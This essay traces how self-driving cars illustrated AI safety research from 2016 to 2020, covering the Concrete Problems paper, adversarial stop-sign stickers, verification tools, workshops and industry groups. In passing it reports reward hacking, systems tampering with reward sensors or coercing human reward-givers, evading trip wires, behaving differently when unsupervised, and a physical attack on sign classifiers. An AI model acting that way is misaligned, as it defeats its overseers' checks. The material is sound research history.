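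Other researchers soon applied the idea to cars. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) cites a 2017 conference paper titled "Concrete problems for autonomous vehicle safety". The table below lists the five problems with the 2016 paper's robot examples, along with driving examples based on the same definitions.

| Problem | Cleaning robot | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects: the goal leaves out something that matters | Knocks over a vase because the direct path is faster | Arrives on time but holds up an ambulance |
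| Reward hacking: the system gets a high score without doing the task | Disables its own vision so that it finds no mess | Circles an empty car park to collect points for accident-free miles |
| Scalable oversight: people cannot check everything | Must tell a sweet wrapper from a lost phone without always asking | Learns from people who can review only a few of its miles |
| Safe exploration: the system does harm while learning | Tries a wet mop on an electrical socket | Tries a new way of merging into real traffic |
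| Distributional shift: conditions differ from those in training | Uses a factory's harsh chemicals in an office | Meets snow after training in sunshine |

Some made-up numbers show how the vase example of side effects works. Suppose the designer gives the robot 10 points for moving a box across a room and takes off 1 point per second. The direct path takes 5 seconds and goes through a vase, while the path around it takes 8. The direct path earns 5 points and the detour earns 2, so a robot that maximizes its score breaks the vase. A penalty of more than 3 points for breaking the vase would make the detour the better choice, but the designer would then need another penalty for the socket, another for the walls, and so on for everything else in the room.

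Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for a general penalty for changing the surroundings. The crudest version penalises the robot according to how far the room is from its initial state. This would give the robot a reason to stop anybody else from changing the room. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing can be harmful too, for example if the robot is carrying something heavy and suddenly stops. They suggested using a behaviour known to be safe, if inefficient, as the baseline instead, and improving on that.

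For a car this last difficulty is serious, because stopping dead in the fast lane of a motorway is one of the most dangerous things it can do. The safe fallback would be to slow down and pull over, which already takes some skill. In other respects the problem fits cars less well, because people have had a century to learn what harm driving does, and no engineer would forget to penalize hitting a pedestrian. Car designers mostly know what the car must avoid hitting, as the robot must avoid the vase, and have more trouble getting the car to recognise it. Amodei used driving to explain side effects in the podcast, but his example was a human who takes the children to school and has the common sense not to run anybody over on the way.

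**Reward hacking** is clearest in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Amodei said in the podcast that self-driving cars often used reinforcement learning. Driving researchers did study it, but there is little sign that companies used it to train the cars they put on public roads. Uber's test car, for example, tracked and classified objects, and its engineers had set the limits on its braking, so a car like that had no reward to hack.

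A self-driving car's designers can make the mistake behind reward hacking, a badly designed objective, even if the car does not learn to exploit it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied eight simple checks to the reward functions in earlier research on driving and found nearly universal flaws. They thought the checks would also work for hand-written cost functions and performance metrics. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar point about cars assembled from separate modules, whose designers also have to combine conflicting aims such as speed and safety into one measure.

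**Scalable oversight.** The robot's owner could judge its work properly by inspecting the office for hours, but nobody will do that for every training example. The robot has to learn mostly from quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and from a few careful judgements. Amodei and colleagues proposed testing whether a learning system could learn nearly as fast if it saw its reward on only a random 10% of its attempts.

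Car developers have a mild version of this problem, since they cannot review every mile and crashes are too rare to learn much from. But most adults can tell good driving from bad, and there are plenty of human drivers to imitate. The problem is much harder for systems whose work people cannot judge even when they have plenty of time, and the example of a car does not show this.

Safe exploration is a problem for systems that learn by experiment, because they have to try actions whose results they cannot yet predict. Engineers can give a robot helicopter a rule that overrides its learned behaviour whenever it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues thought such rules were adequate when only a few things could go wrong and the designers knew all of them. They also recommended learning in simulation first. *A Survey of Deep Learning Applications to Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2019)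 likewise lists simulation as a requirement for learning methods that need many attempts, and says that any real-world training or testing must be safe. With simulators, closed tracks and a human ready to brake, a car can usually learn to avoid collisions without having one. Developers still gather data on public roads, at some risk to other people.

**Distributional shift** is the problem that fits cars best. A machine learning system can do badly in new conditions and still report high confidence. The paper's example of a safety check that could fail silently, one that relies on the visual system to judge whether a route is clear, would apply equally to a self-driving car. Amodei and colleagues wanted a system to do well in new conditions where possible, and otherwise to detect that it was doing badly.

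One standard way to estimate performance in new conditions is to reweight old data. If 1% of a car's training pictures show night but half of its driving will be at night, each night picture counts 0.5/0.01 = 50 times and each day picture about half a time, so 1% of the pictures carry half the weight in the estimate. If there are no night pictures, there is nothing to reweight. The technique also assumes that the same picture always has the same correct answer, which nobody can check without labelled data from the new conditions. It is therefore least reliable when conditions have changed most, which is when a car's passengers need an accurate estimate.

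A system that detects an unfamiliar situation could ask a person what to do, but Amodei and colleagues pointed out that there may not be time, so the alternative is to act cautiously. Uber's software kept changing its label for Elaine Herzberg, a sign that it had not identified what was in front of the car. A car designed to slow down at such signs might not have killed her.

### What a car leaves out

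Self-driving cars are good for explaining why rare events matter, why a confident system may be wrong, and how hard it is to keep a human ready to take over. But they can make it seem that an AI would be safe if it saw and understood enough.

When a cleaning robot's objective is wrong, making the robot more capable gives it more ways to cheat. Amodei and colleagues discussed systems that tamper with the sensor that computes their reward, and noted that if a human supplies the reward, the system has an incentive to coerce that human. They proposed "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that would reveal a cheating system, but conceded that a sufficiently capable system might recognise the trap and do its damage elsewhere.

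A car maker can safely assume that a car will never work any of this out. MIRI's research agenda from the same year (Taylor et al., 2016) excluded such assumptions. It described methods that depended on a system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy as unsatisfactory in the long term, because they would stop working as systems improved. The engineers and the superintelligence researchers disagreed partly about whether to plan for such improvement, and a self-driving car hardly raises that question because it gets better only at driving.

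The cleaning robot stayed in use as an example longer than the paper's modest framing did. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls the paper a landmark of a field that "focuses on long-term risks" from AGI, which is close to the association Amodei and colleagues had tried to loosen. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, presented a new list, partly in response to large-scale models. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who had worked on the first list, were co-authors, and "alignment" was now one of the four main headings. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still introduces safety with the household cleaning robot.

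### The five problems and two real crashes

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, applied the original paper's vocabulary to real incidents. Their workshop paper appeared online in 2024, but its newest references are from early 2020, so it dates from the period of the Uber and Tesla investigations. They took three of the five problems, leaving out reward hacking and distributional shift, and looked for a case of each.

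Raji and Dobbe put the fatal Uber and Tesla crashes under safe exploration. Uber was collecting data with test drivers and Tesla with its customers' cars, so in their view both companies were in effect testing unfinished products on the public. Reporters had focused on the engineering failures: Uber's software did not identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, and Tesla's did not distinguish a white lorry from the sky. Raji and Dobbe thought this missed the point, because the companies expected such failures and had safeguards for them, which people did not use. Uber's managers could review how their operators behaved but rarely did, and Joshua Brown, the Tesla driver, could have braked at any time.

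Raji and Dobbe slightly overstate the case when they call Uber's "inadequate safety culture" the official cause, since the NTSB's probable cause was the operator's distraction. Their choice of heading is also debatable. In the 2016 paper the learning system explores, whereas in Tempe the company did, by sending out a car that was not ready. The perception failures look more like distributional shift. But no other heading would have covered the operator's phone use or the managers' neglect either, and the investigators directed most of their criticism at those.

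Their other cases do not involve driving. For side effects they used the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations. Subscribers sued over the exposure of private records. They argued that companies sometimes know a system will harm people with less power and go ahead anyway, which a definition of accidents based on the designer's intentions does not cover. For scalable oversight they used IBM's Watson, on which a Texas cancer centre spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so Watson was trained on guidelines and journal articles instead. After regulators approved a new drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, doctors revised their treatment guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations.

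Raji and Dobbe concluded that researchers should start from real incidents and pay more attention to engineering practice and to everyone a system affects. The NTSB already investigates crashes that way, so safety engineers would have found this familiar. Amodei and colleagues could reply that they meant to list problems that machine learning researchers could run experiments on, and had said that solving side effects would not replace extensive testing or careful thought by designers. Raji and Dobbe's cases are a good reason not to use the paper's five headings as a checklist for investigating crashes.

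## Talks and workshops at machine learning conferences, 2016–2019

Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, ran a workshop called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" in New York on 23 June 2016, the week the paper came out. It was part of ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Like the paper, it covered unfamiliar inputs, changing conditions, and ways for people to notice when a system has stopped working properly. The paper used a cleaning robot as its example, but in the workshop's call for papers, Steinhardt (2016) named autonomous driving and automated surgical assistants as the high-stakes applications.

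His co-organisers included Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor of MIRI, whose main concern was superintelligence. They were evidently willing to lead with driving in a call addressed to machine learning researchers, so a mention of self-driving cars in a call for papers is poor evidence of its organisers' main concerns. The call never used the word "safety", but it expressed the hope of making AI "robust and beneficial in the long run", which closely follows the wording of the 2015 open letter.

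The word "safety" arrived in the abstract for the second *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* workshop, held at NIPS in Barcelona in December 2016. The organisers connected their questions to "guaranteeing the safety" of new applications, "such as self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants". They also asked how to deploy autonomous systems on a scale where people could no longer monitor them, which is a worry about AI in general. They called the field they hoped to build "reliability engineering". The abstract for the 2017 edition, at ICML, kept both examples.

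CSER, the Cambridge centre that co-sponsored the Barcelona workshop, told its readers that the workshop had featured 29 papers "in AI safety" and had encouraged leading researchers to publish on the subject. The same papers thus counted as reliability research for a machine learning audience and as AI safety for people who followed work on extinction. Self-driving cars helped to explain the papers to the machine learning audience, while the other readers did not need that example.

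Other organisers of the time used a car as their example of a demanding application. *The AAAI-18 Workshop on Engineering Dependable and Secure Machine Learning Systems*, held in February 2018, contrasted an autonomous car with an investment recommendation system because people might need a different level of trust in each. Microsoft's *Safe Autonomous Cyber Physical Systems Workshop 2016*, a one-day event held 17 days after the Carnegie Mellon workshop, covered drivers' adaptation to automation, intelligent vehicles, small drones and robots that influence human behaviour, according to its programme. Eric Horvitz closed the day with "Reflections on Safety in AI Systems", so the phrase there covered robots, drones and cars together.

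### The altered stop signs

The best-known driving experiment of these years was about adversarial examples and used no self-driving car. Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly so that a trained model gives the wrong answer. Researchers had mostly made them by changing the pixels of a digital image. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) tested whether such examples would still work on a real object that a camera sees from changing distances and angles.

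The researchers printed posters and stickers for a stop sign and designed some of them to resemble graffiti, which people are used to ignoring. They tested two image classifiers they had built, one trained on American road signs and the other mainly on German ones. On ordinary test images, the first was right 91% of the time and the second 95.7%. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier labelled the altered sign as one particular speed-limit sign and had correctly labelled the unaltered sign from the same position.

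The laboratory test used 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away. For the road test, the team fixed a smartphone to a car, started filming about 250 feet from the sign and drove towards it at up to 20 miles per hour. They checked every tenth frame because they expected a real car to classify only some frames and take a majority vote.

| Alteration | Classifier | Success in still photographs | Success in video from the car |
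|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American | 66.7% | Not tested |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | German | 80% | 87.5% |

If 85% of the frames are wrong, a majority vote will usually be wrong too. However, the laboratory percentages come from only 15 positions, each worth 6.7 percentage points. The main weakness is that Eykholt and colleagues cropped every image to the sign by hand before classifying it. When they cropped the images more or less at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the abstract stickers produced the intended speed limit about 70% of the time on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. More importantly for someone in the car, the American classifier gave some wrong answer in 90% of cases and the German one in 100%.

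Other computer vision researchers criticized the result because the images were cropped. A classifier labels a picture that is almost entirely sign, but a car's camera sees a whole street, so the car needs a *detector*, which first has to find the things worth labelling and draw a box around each. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the other team's photographs and videos. Both found the altered signs about as well as genuine ones. Lu and colleagues considered the effect too large to need a test of statistical significance.

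They gave several reasons why a detector should be harder to fool:

- Detectors draw their boxes inaccurately, so the altered pattern appears in a slightly different place within the box each time and would have to work in all of them.
- Cropping tightly and resizing removes most of the effect of distance and viewing angle, which the experiment was supposed to test.
- The two classifiers worked on images of only 32 by 32 pixels. YOLO bases each prediction on a region of at least 64 by 64, so an attacker would probably have to change more of it.
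- A detector also uses what surrounds the sign, which a tight crop removes.

Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown an altered object that fooled a detector. They allowed that detectors might be vulnerable and called the question "of the first importance". In December 2017, two months after this narrow technical objection appeared, Eykholt and several colleagues answered it by reporting that an improved version of their method worked on YOLO. A paper at one of the 2019 workshops on AI safety presented another attack on detectors.

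In 2018 Justin Gilmer and colleagues, most of them at Google, raised a broader objection that lasted better. They pointed out that a vandal who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it down. Signs also disappear behind branches or in storms, so a car that is safe only when it detects every sign is already unsafe. On this view, the stickers show that image classifiers work very differently from human vision, but are a poor guide to what is likely to cause a crash. Tampering played no part in the crashes that killed Joshua Brown and Elaine Herzberg.

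### Steering tests and a collision-avoidance system

Two tools from 2017 looked for mistakes that occur without an attacker. Testing a network normally requires someone to provide the right answer for every test image. DeepXplore, by Kexin Pei and colleagues, addresses this problem by searching for inputs on which several networks trained for the same job disagree, since at least one of them must then be wrong. It also tries to activate as many of each network's internal units as possible, much as software testers try to run every line of a program.

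Pei and colleagues tried DeepXplore on 15 networks and five datasets and found thousands of errors, on average one within a second on an ordinary laptop. Their leading example was a self-driving car crashing into a guard rail, though no car had done so. The network predicted a steering angle from a recorded picture of a road, and slightly darkening the picture could make it predict a turn in the wrong direction. The other four datasets covered handwritten digits, general photographs, and two kinds of malicious software.

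DeepTest, by Yuchi Tian and colleagues, was entirely about driving. The team tested three of the best entries in a public contest, run by the online teaching company Udacity, to predict steering angles from camera images. They added artificial rain, fog, blur and lighting changes to the images. A driver would steer almost the same way in light rain as in dry weather, so they counted a large change in the predicted angle as an error. They found thousands of errors and judged that many could lead to fatal crashes.

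The word "could" is needed because both tools evaluated predictions on single recorded images. On a road, one wrong steering angle changes the following camera images, and the next prediction may correct the mistake or make it worse. The contest entries were also very different from the systems that companies were testing on public roads. The experiments are better evidence about distributional shift than about the danger of any particular car.

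The most ambitious safety result of that year concerned aircraft. Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford built Reluplex, a tool that can either prove that a neural network will never behave in a specified way or find an input that makes it do so. They tested it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype consisted of 45 small networks with 300 internal units each.

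A rectified linear unit (ReLU) passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise gives zero. It therefore has two states, and for any fixed combination of states, standard linear programming can handle the whole network. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros, which is too many to check one at a time. Reluplex leaves a unit's state undecided for as long as it can and splits the problem into two cases only when it has to. With it, Katz and colleagues could verify networks about ten times larger than earlier methods had managed.

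One property they checked was that, within certain ranges of distance and speed, the system would never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. An engineer can define this precisely because each network receives only five numbers, which describe the two aircraft's speeds and relative position. Nobody could define the pedestrian in a crosswalk from Mike Wagner's slides at Carnegie Mellon that precisely. Drones were therefore the better example for people who wanted proof, though cars still better illustrated why proof was so hard to get.

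### Why cars suited a talk

Eykholt and colleagues gave several reasons for choosing road signs, only one of which was that signs matter for safety. Signs are visually simple, which makes an alteration hard to hide, and they stand outdoors, where light, distance and angle keep changing, so a successful attack on them is impressive. They are also a plausible target, because an attacker who cannot get into a car's software can still reach the objects it depends on. The team ran the same test on a microwave oven, and one sticker caused it to be classified as a "phone" in 90% of the images, but the stop sign became the famous example.

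The stop sign also suits a 20-minute talk because nobody in the audience will dispute that a car should stop at one, so the speaker can go straight to why the network misread the sign. A speaker who uses the paperclip machine has to persuade listeners that it could exist before discussing how to make it safe, and one who talks about biased lending may have to begin with what counts as fair.

Cars were also a convenient example for practical reasons. Anyone could download labelled photographs of American and German road signs, or Udacity's driving images. Companies with an interest in automated driving provided money for research. Berkeley DeepDrive, a university centre in the field with industrial sponsors, helped fund the stop-sign work, alongside the National Science Foundation and several charities. These reasons would have made cars a common example whether or not researchers considered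 them the greatest danger from AI.

### Counting the papers

Safety engineers had their own conference, SAFECOMP, which a European group of experts on industrial computer systems founded in 1979. Barbara Gallina, who chaired it in 2018, wrote in its *Conference Program and Practical Information* (2018) that driverless cars were perhaps the autonomous systems best known to non-specialists, and that the mainstream media were already discussing their safety. The specialists had wider interests. Three of the 20 papers in the main programme had automated driving in their titles, and the keynote speakers discussed tiny machines made of DNA, the reuse of safety evidence between industries such as aviation and cars, and equipment for drilling rock.

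The conference also hosted the first International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering, or WAISE, whose name closely matches the field the White House had asked for in Recommendation 19. The first sentence of the call for papers, reproduced in CPS-VO's *WAISE 2018*, mentions liability for accidents "involving, for example, autonomous cars", and the organisers used the same sentence the next year, in EasyChair's *WAISE 2019*. But the list of topics includes all five problems from the 2016 paper, from side effects to distributional shift, as well as value alignment and the weaponization of AI. The steering committee included Philip Koopman, a car safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon, as well as Stuart Russell and Roman Yampolskiy, who had both written about the risks of much more capable machines.

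Two similar workshops began at general AI conferences in 2019. SafeAI was held at AAAI in Honolulu in January, and AISafety at IJCAI in Macao in August. Huáscar Espinoza, an organiser of WAISE, helped edit the proceedings of both. CEUR-WS's *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (2019) lists editors from the University of Cambridge and the arms maker Lockheed Martin. CEUR-WS's *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (2019) adds Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, who had spoken on "medium term" safety at Carnegie Mellon. The organisers also wanted an engineering audience. In the call for the Macao workshop, EasyChair's *AISafety 2019*, they argued that the assumptions behind traditional safety engineering were inadequate for systems that learn.

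dblp, an online index of computer science publications, lists the contents of these four proceedings under *37th SAFECOMP Workshops 2018* and *38th SAFECOMP Workshops 2019* (both for WAISE), *SafeAI@AAAI 2019* (Honolulu) and *AISafety@IJCAI 2019* (Macao). The table counts a paper as being about driving if its title, session or abstract identifies it as such. The totals include invited talks.

| Workshop | Papers | About driving | Share |
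|---|---|---|---|
| WAISE 2018 | 17 | 7 | 41% |
| WAISE 2019 | 13 | 3 | 23% |
| SafeAI 2019 | 22 | 4 | 18% |
| AISafety 2019 | 21 | 4 | 19% |
| All four | 73 | 18 | 25% |

The count is rough. Titles alone would give 14 papers instead of 18, because some papers in the driving sessions had general titles. The count may also be too low, since papers about uncertainty or image recognition may well have used pictures of roads. The seventh driving paper at WAISE 2018, *Improving Image Classification Robustness Using Predictive Data Augmentation* (Harisubramanyabalaji, Réhman and colleagues, 2018), is one of these. It is about helping autonomous vehicles classify traffic signs, but its title doesn't mention driving. A WAISE 2019 paper about the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a driverless car should hit, is not in the table but arguably belongs there.

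Driving was by far the most common application in the four proceedings. Judging by titles, no other application had more than one paper in any of them. About three quarters of the papers were about something else, mostly methods rather than any particular machine. The share of driving papers was higher among the safety engineers (10 of 30) than at the two AI conferences (8 of 43), as one would expect if cars came into the subject mainly through people who already worked on vehicles.

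The rest of the AI conference programmes would have looked familiar to MIRI. Peter Eckersley's invited talk in Honolulu was subtitled "why your AGI should not have a utility function". CSER reported that the best paper there came from IBM and dealt with hidden backdoors in neural networks. In Macao, two titles mentioned driving, while five mentioned value alignment, AGI, side effects or "wireheading", in which a system tampers with its own reward.

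Session and workshop titles suggest that cars were not the default meaning of "AI safety". The Honolulu organisers called their whole workshop "Artificial Intelligence Safety" and named one session "Safety in Automated Driving" and another "New Paradigms in AI and AGI Safety". The sessions on cars and AGI both needed a more specific name, so neither field had the general term to itself. Computer vision researchers also ran a workshop series entirely about cars, which reached its second edition in 2020 as *SAIAD 2020*, short for "Safe Artificial Intelligence for Automated Driving". They would not have needed to add "for Automated Driving" if listeners had taken safe AI to mean cars.

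Researchers who did work on cars often treated AI as a way to make driving safer. For *A Systematic Literature Review about the impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Nascimento, Vismari and colleagues (2019) searched seven databases for papers on AI, safety and autonomous vehicles, and kept 59 after screening. In 48 of them (81%), AI was used to improve safety, for example by detecting lanes, pedestrians or obstacles. The other 11 treated AI as a possible source of danger, and were mostly about testing, ethics and trust.

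Nascimento and colleagues wrote that AI researchers and car makers expected automation to cut accidents, while system-safety specialists doubted that anyone could assure the safety of software that learns. They had presented an early version of this argument at WAISE 2018. Their keywords would have picked up many ordinary papers about sensors, so 81% probably overstates the share of researchers who had considered the question and reached an optimistic view. The figure is still a reason to be cautious with press and policy documents that mention AI, safety and cars together, because many of them are about how AI might make roads safer rather than the harm it might do.

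### DeepMind's three headings

While the workshop organisers were grouping self-driving cars with alignment, researchers at DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, were separating safety problems by type. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced very simple computer games in which a program moves around a grid of squares. Each game isolates one of eight problems that can arise without a car or robot, such as whether a program lets people interrupt it or whether it behaves the same way when its supervisor is absent.

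Each game keeps two scores. One is the reward, which the program sees and learns to increase. The other, which the program never sees, measures whether it did what the designers wanted. If the two scores differ, a program can earn a high reward by behaving badly, which Leike and colleagues called a *specification* problem. If the scores agree and the program still fails, for instance because the layout has changed since training, they called it a *robustness* problem. They tested two advanced learning programs of the time on the games, and neither solved them satisfactorily.

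In September 2018 DeepMind's safety researchers started a blog, and its first post, by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, added assurance as a third heading alongside specification and robustness. *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018), a notice by Victoria Krakovna, who had worked on the gridworlds, quotes the plan for later posts to fit broadly within these three headings. Outside the company, *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) used the scheme to organise a survey of the field. It described specification as defining a system's purpose, robustness as designing it to withstand disturbances, and assurance as monitoring, understanding and controlling it while it runs.

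A self-driving car is a very good example for two of these headings. The altered stop sign is a robustness problem, because everyone agrees what the car should do and the difficulty is getting it to do so under bad conditions. The Tempe crash, in which the operator was looking at her phone, is a case of failed assurance. The car is a weaker example of specification, the heading that covers the paperclip machine, because hardly anyone disagrees about what counts as a crash, which is also why the car was so useful in talks.

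Krakovna and her co-organisers used the three headings for a workshop at ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, in New Orleans in May 2019. One of its main goals, according to Krakovna (2019) in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, was to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety. The organisers put reward hacking and side effects next to fairness under specification, and verification, which the Reluplex team worked on, under robustness. In ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning*, they described the subject as the safety problems that machine learning already had and those that might get worse as systems became more advanced. They therefore defined it by a list of failures and did not use any one machine to illustrate them.

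Another workshop at the same conference shows that the word "safety" no longer depended much on cars. Adebayo, Lakkaraju and colleagues wrote in *Debugging Machine Learning Models* that "certain safety challenges" limited the use of machine learning. They had in mind decisions about hiring, bail, parole and lending. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the organisers, had introduced the subject three years earlier with autonomous driving and surgery.

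## Industry groups: the Partnership on AI and the car makers' consortia

In 2016 Google joined two industry groups concerned with safety. In April its self-driving car project, Ford, Lyft, Uber and Volvo formed the Self-Driving Coalition for Safer Streets to press for federal action on driverless cars. Later that year Google and its laboratory DeepMind helped to found the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice in the use of AI. The coalition talked about road deaths and rarely mentioned AI, while the Partnership treated transport as one of several uses for AI.

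### The Partnership's safety theme

The Partnership on AI's *About Us* lists Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google (with DeepMind), IBM and Microsoft as the companies whose researchers led the founding. Six board members from non-profit organisations joined in 2017. Nick Bostrom and Oren Etzioni, who disagreed about the danger of superintelligence, both welcomed the new body.

The Partnership divided its work into six themes, the first of which was "Safety-Critical AI". Its examples of safety-critical areas were healthcare and transportation, where it thought AI could prevent thousands of deaths. It said that AI tools that supplemented or replaced human decisions had to be safe, trustworthy and "aligned with the ethics and preferences" of the people they affected. The theme combined a term from safety engineering, "safety-critical", with "aligned", which was becoming the superintelligence researchers'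 term. Systems that help drivers avoid crashes came under a different theme, on collaboration between people and AI.

The order of the themes probably meant little. When the Partnership's executive director described them to Congress in April 2018, she put jobs first and safety second (Lyons 2018, *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*). Safety was one of the three themes that got a working group straight away.

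The group first met in May 2018 at Microsoft's offices in San Francisco. Ashish Kapoor, a Microsoft researcher, and Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, chaired it. Eckersley gave the talk on AGI and utility functions in Honolulu the following January. In *“Safety-Critical AI” Working Group launches in San Francisco*, the Partnership suggested that members might write a toolkit for engineers, assess existing safety-critical systems to identify best practices, or encourage more open-source work.

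The Partnership on AI's members then wrote a charter, *Safety-Critical AI*, in which they called the safety of AI an urgent short-term question in medicine, transportation, engineering and computer security, and also "a pressing longer-term question" as the technology became more capable. Russell and colleagues had divided their research agenda in much the same way, but they mentioned self-driving cars throughout the short-term half, while the charter mentions only "transportation".

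Most of the charter consists of questions about who decides what counts as safe, how developers choose the limits they build into a system, how to measure whether those limits work, and whether training or certification would help. The members also hoped to use successes in one field as a template for others, though they did not say which field had the successes.

The working group's charter used "AI safety" without a qualifier, so its readers would have connected the phrase with hospitals, transport, hacked computers and future systems. The Partnership on AI gave the public a narrower description in *Working Group Charters*, which summarised the group's subject as the use of AI in safety-critical environments and left out the longer-term question.

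### SafeLife and the incident database

In *Safety Critical AI*, the Partnership later credited its safety programme with three results: a test environment called SafeLife, support for the AI Incident Database, and norms for publishing AI research responsibly. None was a standard for any of the four fields in the charter, and none was mainly about cars.

SafeLife tests whether a program can do its job without damaging its surroundings, the problem Amodei and colleagues had called negative side effects. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built it on Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell survives only with two or three. These rules produce patterns that stay still, oscillate or spread, and disturbing one cell can destroy a whole pattern.

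The program moves around the grid, adding and removing living cells. It gets three points for each living cell it puts in a marked place, one for each unwanted red cell it removes, and one for reaching the exit. Green patterns don't affect this score. A careful program would leave them alone anyway, and a second score, not used in training, measures how much it has disturbed them.

That score depends on a comparison with what would have happened without the program. Some boards contain cells that produce random growth, so a single snapshot would differ by chance. Wainwright and Eckersley therefore ran the board without the program for as long as the program had run, recorded another 1,000 steps, and calculated how often each cell was green. They did the same after the program had finished. The difference between the two maps is the least work needed to turn one into the other, as if the green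 cells were piles of earth. A pattern that has vanished therefore adds much more to the difference than one that has shifted slightly.

The first programs they trained were good at the tasks and very destructive. Some learned that the easiest way to remove red cells was to disrupt everything. The Partnership described in *Introducing SafeLife* what happened when the researchers added a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state:

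- On a still board, a program that had to remove patterns took out most of the red cells without harming the green ones, though it worked much more slowly.
- A program that had to build patterns became too cautious to build anything and wandered around the board.
- On a board with random growth, the program first destroyed the cells that caused the growth, because growth counted as change.
- In a maze, even a very small penalty stopped programs from finding the exit.

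Amodei and colleagues had predicted the third result in 2016, when they discussed the cleaning robot. The experiment supports their argument, but only for a simple game and a penalty that the researchers already knew was crude.

Wainwright and Eckersley mention a car only in a footnote. Some researchers measure side effects against what would have happened if the program had stopped acting a moment ago, and the footnote points out that, by this measure, letting go of the wheel might count as the least disruptive choice for a program driving a car. The Partnership's public announcement called side effects one of the thorniest problems "in AI safety" and illustrated them with a robot that must fetch coffee without stepping on the cat, robbing the grocer or crashing the stock market to lower the price of beans. Wainwright (2020) used the coffee robot again in October 2020 in *Introducing the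 SafeLife Leaderboard*, which invited other researchers to compete. Like the White House, the Partnership mentioned transport when it listed where AI might do harm, but used a household robot to explain research on AI safety.

Sean McGregor, a machine learning engineer, began work on the incident database in late 2018 with the Partnership's help. His paper *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) argued that companies kept repeating one another's mistakes because nobody collected them. The Partnership launched the database that November with *When AI Systems Fail*, also by McGregor. One of his models for the database was aviation, where an "accident" involves death or substantial damage and an "incident" only raises the risk of one, like a cockpit fire that the crew puts out at once. The other was the public list of computer security flaws, which numbers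 each flaw so that everyone can refer to it.

In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council had also recommended that car makers learn from the airlines' practice of sharing data. The new database used aviation's method to record incidents, including those involving cars. McGregor introduced the subject with three failures: a stock market "flash crash" in 2010, an autonomous car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a wrongful arrest in 2019 that resulted from facial recognition.

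He did suggest how the database could help engineers working on self-driving cars. A Chinese police camera system had publicly identified a woman as a jaywalker after detecting her photograph on the side of a bus. An engineer who found this case in the database would know to include pictures of people in the car's tests.

The Partnership's later safety work moved further from cars. Its post *Agents of Change* describes guidance on deploying general-purpose models, released shortly before the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and a plan by what the organisation now called its "AI Safety team" for monitoring AI agents.

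### How the car companies talked about safety

The Self-Driving Coalition's spokesman was David Strickland, a former head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency that regulates cars. Fortune (2016) reported that the coalition planned to cooperate with politicians, officials and ordinary people so that self-driving cars could make roads safer and bring other benefits to society. The companies announced the coalition on 26 April, eleven days before Joshua Brown died in his Tesla.

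Speaking for the coalition, Strickland told a House subcommittee in June 2017 that 35,092 people had died on American roads in 2015 and that driver error caused an estimated 94% of crashes (*Testimony of David L. Strickland*, 2017). He thought fully self-driving cars were very likely to reduce deaths significantly because they would remove human error. The 94% is an upper limit on the share of crashes that automation could prevent, and cars that make mistakes of their own will prevent fewer. Strickland did not estimate how many crashes the software would cause.

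He asked Congress to leave safety standards to the federal government, so that companies would not face different rules in every state. He also wanted NHTSA to exempt more vehicles from rules written with a human driver in mind, as long as the vehicles were equally safe. The testimony does not mention AI or machine learning. The coalition presented safety as the reason to allow the cars, as did most of the papers that Nascimento and colleagues reviewed.

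Ford, General Motors and Toyota set up the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium in 2019 with SAE International, the engineering society that created the industry's scale of automation. Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, reported that the consortium planned guidelines on testing, interaction with other road users and data sharing. Congress had failed to pass a law on automated vehicles the year before, and a survey by the motoring organisation AAA had found that 71% of Americans were afraid to ride in one. The companies wanted to fill the gap in the rules and reassure the public. They too spoke of the safety of automated vehicles, and the Smart Cities Dive account of the launch does not mention AI.

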